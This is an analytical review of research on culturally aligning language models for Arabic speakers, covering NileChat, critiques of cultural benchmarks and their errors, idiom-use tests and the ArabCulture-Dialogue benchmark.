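Diab had worked on multilingual training before the 2024 study, as a co-author of the 2022 paper on XGLM, a family of Meta models trained on text in 30 languages, with extra weight on languages with less text. That approach uses one model for many languages. A later alternative is to collect and create data for particular communities.

In *NileChat*, El Mekki, Atou and colleagues (2025) did this for Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. They started with a small general model, Qwen-2.5-3B, and used a much larger one, Cohere's Command R+, to produce most of the new dialect text. The larger model translated 5.5 million English educational texts into the two dialects. It also wrote stories, reviews, blog posts and conversations in the voices of local personas, which the team built from World Values Survey responses. To ground this writing in local life,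 the team supplied news articles, Wikipedia pages, proverbs and lines from television shows. They also gathered web pages about each country's heritage, including its food, festivals and music.

After NileChat was trained on a mixture that also included English, French and MSA, its score on a test of cultural knowledge rose from 2.86 to 5.72 out of 10 for Egypt and from 2.31 to 5.86 for Morocco. Its accuracy on reading comprehension in Egyptian Arabic rose from 51% to 73%. On survey questions about values, it beat the original model in 11 of 13 areas for each country.

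The gains in knowledge and comprehension are large for a model of this size, but the result on values is less impressive than it looks. El Mekki and colleagues used the World Values Survey both to write the personas and to test the model, so NileChat was in effect trained for the test. General models can also catch up by being larger: Gemma-3-12B, with four times as many parameters, scored above 8.7 on Egyptian culture without any of this training. The judge was another Gemma model and may have been biased towards Gemma-3-12B, but the gap is wide.

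Training a model on Arabic does not guarantee a good result either. Wedgwood and colleagues found that Jais, a model built for Arabic, was worse at predicting answers in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco than all four general models. Dedicated data is probably most justified for dialect and for models cheap enough to run locally. The *NileChat* method also needs a larger model that already writes the language reasonably well, and El Mekki and colleagues warn that no such model may exist for languages such as Berber.

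### Should a model share a population's opinions?

On each survey question, NileChat's score was the share of people who had chosen the same answer. A model can therefore score highest by always giving the most popular answer, even if that answer is a prejudice. The 2024 study, which included questions about immigrant neighbours and whether immigration increases crime, has the same problem. If the real person did not want immigrants next door, the model gained credit for giving the same answer.

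AlKhamissi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They prefer the term "cultural trends" to "biases" because "bias" sounds like a fault. In their view, a model can lean towards one culture without being dangerous or stereotyping people, and may simply reflect what a population thinks. This is fair for a question such as how important friends are in life, but less convincing for questions about race, where the common view may itself be a stereotype. They also use "bias" themselves when they describe the models' closeness to Americans as "Anglocentric bias".

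Some people who build such systems share this objection. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) warns against entrenching harmful content "under the guise of representativeness" and describes a method designed to dampen extreme preferences within a group. Diab argues, however, that an unadapted model still presents one society's values to everyone. Americans have prejudices too, so leaving a model unadapted does not avoid the problem.

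Others measure how closely models' answers match survey responses without saying that they should match. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which studies how safety training suppresses models' cultural knowledge, takes no position on that question and calls for communities to deliberate about it. Wedgwood and colleagues also take no position.

Distinguishing between describing a population and advising a person resolves much of the dispute. When a journalist asks about Egyptian attitudes to working women, a model should report them accurately, including those the journalist dislikes. When an Egyptian woman asks whether to accept a job, the model's advice should account for the pressures she may face, but it does not have to reflect her neighbours' opinion of working women. On this view, the survey scores are a useful test of knowledge but a poor target for a chatbot's behaviour. Diab later criticized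 both surveys and the use of countries as stand-ins for cultures.

In *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?*, Knoeferle, Möller and colleagues (2025) think a model that adapts to how its user speaks could make communication easier, but that users might also drift towards the model's style and lose some of their linguistic diversity. The paper doesn't discuss opinions, but they could converge in the same way, which would make a model's default values matter more as more people use it.

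Some researchers now ask people to judge the models' answers directly. For *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native speakers from five Arab regions rated six models' replies to 1,623 culturally sensitive prompts and had to explain each rating. A reply can earn a high rating for tact or good sense without repeating the majority's opinion. Raters have prejudices too, but prejudice is easier to spot in written explanations than in survey percentages.

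## Diab's criticism of cultural benchmarks

Diab's 2024 study measured cultural alignment with survey answers and used two countries to represent two cultures. She then co-wrote *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which criticizes tests that work this way. The paper reviews 20 cultural benchmarks and concludes that most of them reduce culture to facts or average opinions. It recommends that social scientists and the communities concerned help design the tests. Its main criticisms are convincing, but its count of faults contains errors, and it does not test whether better benchmarks lead to better models.

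### Four ways of framing culture

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues sort benchmarks by what each one takes culture to be:

- Knowledge: facts and traditions that a model can recall. CulturalBench has 1,227 questions of this kind, covering 45 regions.
- Preference: shared moral, social or political attitudes. NormAd asks models whether everyday behaviour is acceptable in each of 75 countries.
- Dynamics: what people do and express in a particular situation. CuLEmo tests how well models understand emotions across cultures, in six languages.
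- Bias: stereotypes about groups. BBQ checks whether models fall back on stereotypes about Americans when a question leaves the answer unclear.

Diab's survey study belongs under preference. The paper finds that most prominent benchmarks use the first two framings, whereas anthropologists mostly see culture as something people enact and argue over. On the anthropologists' view, one has to know that Egyptian hosts press food on their guests and also judge how a refusal will sound to a particular host.

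### Six faults

The paper then marks each benchmark for six faults. Counting the marks in its table gives these totals:

| Fault | Benchmarks marked | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Data from Western-dominated online platforms | 20 | Social Chemistry 101 inherits the biases of Reddit's users |
| Countries treated as cultures | 6 | LLM-GLOBE equates Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture" |
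| A few annotators speaking for a group | 16 | SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label |
| Moral judgment reduced to survey scales | 7 | MoralBench relies on a theory built from Western samples |
| Assumed consensus | 6 | Social Chemistry 101 collects varied reasoning but trains models on the commonest answers |
| Missing context | 4 | CultureAtlas reduces culture to trivia |

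Assumed consensus is probably the most harmful of these, because it leads a benchmark to count a minority's view as a wrong answer. People from the same country often disagree, as the experts on Egypt did in Diab's hate-speech study.

### What the paper recommends

The central recommendation is for social scientists to co-lead every stage of the work, from defining the problem to evaluating the models. This goes further than Diab's general call for engineers to work with anthropologists, because a co-lead can reject a bad question before anyone collects data for it.

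AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues also want communities to help write the scenarios and check the scoring rules against local interpretations. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) similarly calls for communities to help design evaluations. Neither proposal settles who speaks for a community, a problem Diab's earlier remedies also faced.

Another recommendation is that benchmark designers record disagreement by keeping annotators' reasons, returning to the same questions over time and letting communities identify the disputes that matter. This differs from Diab's advice on hate speech, which is to have several experts settle difficult cases. A platform needs a single decision because it has to keep or delete a post, but a test of a chatbot's advice can accept several answers.

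The paper proposes treating nationality as one layer of identity among several and using all four framings together. It also calls for research on how models behave in realistic settings, citing a 2025 study in which models that expressed little bias still treated social groups differently in simulations.

### Turning a quiz question into a scenario

In an invented example, a benchmark asks what a guest in Egypt who is full should do when the host offers more food. The options are to accept at once, refuse once and then accept, refuse firmly, or offer to pay. Only refusing once and then accepting is marked correct. A model could choose that answer after reading one travel guide, but it would be marked wrong if it chose a different answer because the guest might be ill.

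The same question could become a scenario:

> Salma, who is 24 and from Cairo, is having her first meal with her fiancé's family, in a village near Sohag. His mother has given her most of the meat and now offers her the rest. Salma is full, and she knows that money has been tight since his father lost his job. Her fiancé has warned her that his mother takes a refusal as an insult. What could Salma do?

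Salma could take a small piece and eat it slowly. She could praise the cooking and decline with a blessing on the household. She could also pass the dish to the grandmother, which honours the family and saves the meat for someone who wants it. Mentioning the family's finances would be a mistake.

To score replies, the designers could ask 20 Egyptians of different ages, classes and regions which ones they would find acceptable, and why. Suppose 15 accept taking a small piece, 11 a warm refusal, 6 passing the dish and 1 mentioning money. If a reply needs the approval of a quarter of the panel, the first three all earn full marks. Scoring each reply by its share of approvals would instead reward the most popular answer, as the *NileChat* team's survey test did.

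A second score could test whether the model uses the context. The designers would change one detail, such as making the family rich, and ask both the panel and the model again. A model that only repeats a rule about Egyptian hospitality would give the same advice both times, even if the panel's answers changed.

The panel's answers would also be worth publishing. If the six people who accept passing the dish all come from villages, the answers show a difference within Egypt that is lost when everyone is labeled only as Egyptian.

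This method's one-quarter threshold is arbitrary, and a prejudiced response could pass it, so someone would still have to decide which popular answers are unacceptable. Someone would also have to match each free-text reply to the panel's judgments. Another model could do this cheaply, but AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues warn against using models as cultural judges without outside checks.

### A conflict with the 2024 study

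The critique applies to Diab's own earlier work. It lists anthropological prompting, the method from the 2024 study, among attempts to fix cultural bias. The authors acknowledge that such methods show promise in controlled settings, but write that the methods "fundamentally maintain the flawed premise" that survey data or prompt engineering can capture culture. Three of the four authors, including Diab, had worked on the 2024 study.

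The October 2025 preprint also cited a paper by AlKhamissi and colleagues, apparently the same 2024 study, as a good example of sustained collaboration between computer scientists and social scientists. The version published in March 2026 drops that example but keeps the criticism.

The two papers are easier to reconcile if a survey score is only a rough check, rather than a measure of how well a model understands a culture. Even according to the critique, surveys allow comparisons across many populations and models, but lose nuance.

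When a benchmark is used as a rough check, a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that cannot predict how Egyptians answer a simple question about religion probably knows little about Egypt, but a model may predict the answer correctly and still give Salma bad advice.

Surveys also have an advantage over community workshops because a well-drawn sample includes people who would never volunteer or be invited, so it can show when workshop participants' views are unusual.

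### Weak points in the critique

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues chose their benchmarks by hand, favoring close reading over broad coverage, and they do not claim the set is representative. They also left out some datasets they think handle culture better. The totals therefore do not measure how common each fault is in the field.

The table is also unreliable. It has 21 rows, although the paper refers throughout to 20 benchmarks, and at least two of the rows are not benchmarks.

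One of these is COCO-LM, a training method from Meng, Xiong and colleagues (2021). They used one model to replace some of the words in a text and trained another to restore the originals. They then tested the trained model on standard language tests unrelated to culture. The critique's appendix calls COCO-LM a "pretraining objective", but its main text presents the method as an example of the dynamics framing.

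The other is M-Bias, which the appendix describes as a multilingual collection for detecting stereotypes. But the work the appendix cites, *MBIAS* by Raza, Raval and Chatrath (2024), presents a way to make models' output less biased without losing its meaning. Removing both rows leaves 19 benchmarks, 18 with the platform fault and 15 with the annotation fault. The other totals do not change.

The table also sometimes contradicts the text. In the text, the authors criticize BBQ and CASA, a test for AI agents that browse the web, for lacking context, but they don't mark either one for this in the table. Adding both would raise the number of benchmarks marked as lacking context from four to six. The authors also criticize LLM-GLOBE's use of annotators in the text but not in the table. They cite Moral Stories as an example of culture in context, yet the table lists it as lacking context.

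Some of the marks for platform bias are also puzzling. The paper does not explain how SeaExam, which comes from school exams in Southeast Asia, or BBQ, which was built by hand, came to share the biases of Reddit or Wikipedia.

These errors weaken the totals more than the argument, which relies on particular examples. For instance, equating Arabic with a single Middle Eastern culture is a mistake regardless of how many benchmarks do it.

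The authors acknowledge that they did not study how better benchmarks affect the people who use models, which is a larger gap. Developers tend to improve what they measure, so better tests would plausibly help. But a developer could also train a model on the new scenarios, raising its score while improving little else.

### Testing use as well as recall

In the same month as the critique, Diab and other colleagues released *Beyond Understanding* (Attia, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether models can use cultural knowledge. It tested 22 models on idioms and proverbs, whose meaning is often hard to guess from the words alone. One Egyptian proverb warns against selling water in the water-sellers' village, meaning that one should not try to outsmart experts.

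The team compiled Kinayat, a set of 325 Egyptian idioms from a book published in 1949. Some may be out of date, so the main comparison used 150 of the more familiar ones. GPT-4.1 drafted a sentence in Egyptian Arabic for each idiom, and a native speaker changed or replaced 77 of the sentences.

Each model then did three tasks, all with two options:

| Task | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
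| Choose the correct explanation of an idiom | 78.5% | 95.3% |
| Choose the explanation after seeing the idiom in a sentence | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Choose the idiom that fits a sentence | 64.5% | 85.3% |

Guessing would score 50% on each task, so on average the models beat chance by only half as much when choosing an idiom to use as when explaining one without context.

Part of this difference may come from how the wrong answers were produced. GPT-4.1 wrote the incorrect explanations, while a person picked the incorrect idioms, aiming for plausible ones. If the wrong idioms were more tempting than the wrong explanations, the third task would be harder even for a model that understood and used idioms equally well.

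The third task is also multiple choice, and a model that can recognize the right idiom may not produce it unprompted. Attia and colleagues leave that test to future work, but they did ask the models to explain idioms in their own words. Other models gave these explanations an average grade of 2.19 on a scale from 1 to 5, and human graders were slightly harsher on a sample of 220. Multiple-choice questions probably overstate the models' understanding.

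The results also support Diab's concern about language varieties. Models chose the right explanation for 90.9% of English proverbs, 86.6% of Arabic proverbs and 76.3% of the full set of Egyptian idioms. The comparison slightly disadvantages the idioms, which are shorter and less fixed in form than the proverbs. In a separate task, models supplied the missing last word of 75% of English proverbs but only 11% of Arabic ones.

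*Hire Your Anthropologist!* advises researchers to keep disagreements between annotators, but another part of the study discarded them. Three Egyptians labelled each expression as positive, negative or neutral, and the team tested models only on the 104 of 150 idioms and 105 of 198 proverbs on which all three agreed. This made the scoring simpler.

All 22 models are now old, with the newest dating from mid-2025, but the problem may persist in newer models. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports a similar gap between recognizing a cultural context and acting on it.

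### One Arab culture or several?

Assumed consensus can distort even tests built specifically for Arabic. Keleg (2025), in *LLM Alignment for the Arabs*, describes a test item that asks what men should wear to a family gathering and accepts only a jellabiya and ghutra, a robe and headscarf that would suit mainly some Gulf countries. Another benchmark has more than 8,000 true-or-false statements, all written by a GPT model. It marks as false the statement that men and women can sit together in cafes in Arab culture, so a model loses a point for giving the answer that is correct in Cairo or Beirut.

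Keleg describes two extreme positions on Arab identity. Arab nationalists and people who see Islam as a unifying force stress a common identity. Others stress national identities and ties to ancient peoples such as the Egyptians and Assyrians, and some of them avoid calling themselves Arab. Keleg rejects the assumption of a single Arab culture but does not deny that Arabs have much in common.

Keleg's remedies, which overlap with those of Diab and her co-authors, include research teams drawn from across the region and training data that represents more of its people. Keleg also wants developers to find out what Arabic speakers would use a model for, and in which language or variety. Developers often assume, for example, that people everywhere in the region want to discuss religion with a chatbot.

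Keleg also questions PRISM, a dataset that *Hire Your Anthropologist!* praises for reducing Anglocentric bias. PRISM collected people's preferences among chatbot replies, but only 14 of its 1,500 participants described themselves as Middle Eastern or Arab.

Keleg later helped build ArabCulture-Dialogue, a benchmark that separates Arab countries. Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) present it in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*. It contains 3,471 short conversations from 13 countries, each in both Modern Standard Arabic and the country's dialect. A GPT model drafted the conversations, and two native speakers for each country revised and translated them. The model under test must choose the culturally appropriate reply from three options. The annotators matched the options in length and tone so that style would not reveal the answer.

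About 40% of the conversations involve customs specific to one country. The rest do not, so Arabs share many customs, at least on the everyday topics in this set. Models did worse on the country-specific conversations. With the formal Arabic versions, GPT-5 chose correctly in 96.6% of the general conversations and 90.8% of the country-specific ones. Hala-9B, a small model built for Arabic, scored 82.6% and 71.1%.

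GPT-5 scored about the same overall in formal Arabic (94.3%) as in dialect (94.8%). Writing in dialect was harder for the models. When Al Kautsar and colleagues asked them to continue a conversation in a particular country's dialect, language-identification software recognized the right dialect in only 45% of GPT-5's replies and 51% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The researchers announced the benchmark in August 2026, and an editorial in The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, described a "striking gap" between understanding Arabs and speaking as they do.

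The true gap is probably smaller than the measured one. The software labelled only 72% of GPT-5's formal Arabic as formal, so it seems to make many mistakes. A short sentence can also be correct in several neighbouring dialects. GPT-5 itself graded the quality of the replies, so the 0.96 out of 1 it gave its own dialect writing is not independent evidence.

ArabCulture-Dialogue improves on context but still has three of the six faults that *Hire Your Anthropologist!* describes: it treats countries as cultures, relies on two people to represent each country, and allows only one correct answer. Al Kautsar and colleagues acknowledge that speech varies within each country and that the dataset covers only 13 of the 22 Arab countries.

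### The case for simple tests

Some cultural questions, such as which days make up the weekend in Egypt, have a single right answer, and a model that gets it wrong will give bad advice about opening hours. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, share many of the objections to static tests and to treating countries as cultures, but suggest that "localization" better describes what much current work aims for. A quiz on public holidays can reasonably test whether a product suits local users, as long as nobody presents the score as a measure of cultural understanding.

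Simple tests are also much cheaper. ArabCulture-Dialogue cost about $10,000, or just under $3 for both versions of each conversation, though it built on an existing set of questions. Attia and colleagues paid one annotator $50 for about three hours. At that rate, paying 20 people to spend five minutes each on the Salma scenario would cost about $28, not including the cost of grading replies. For a language that has no cultural tests, several hundred quiz questions would probably reveal more than a few dozen scenarios.

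The results of *Beyond Understanding* suggest that a simple test can also be a good guide to which model is better. The rank correlation between the models' scores for explaining idioms and for choosing which to use is about 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the same four models led both lists. There were exceptions, such as Llama-3.1-70B, which fell from fifth place to twelfth. A developer choosing among these models could have relied on the simpler test most of the time. But a developer using it to decide whether a model was ready for Egyptian users would have missed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which explained 95% of the idioms correctly, chose the wrong one for about one sentence in seven.
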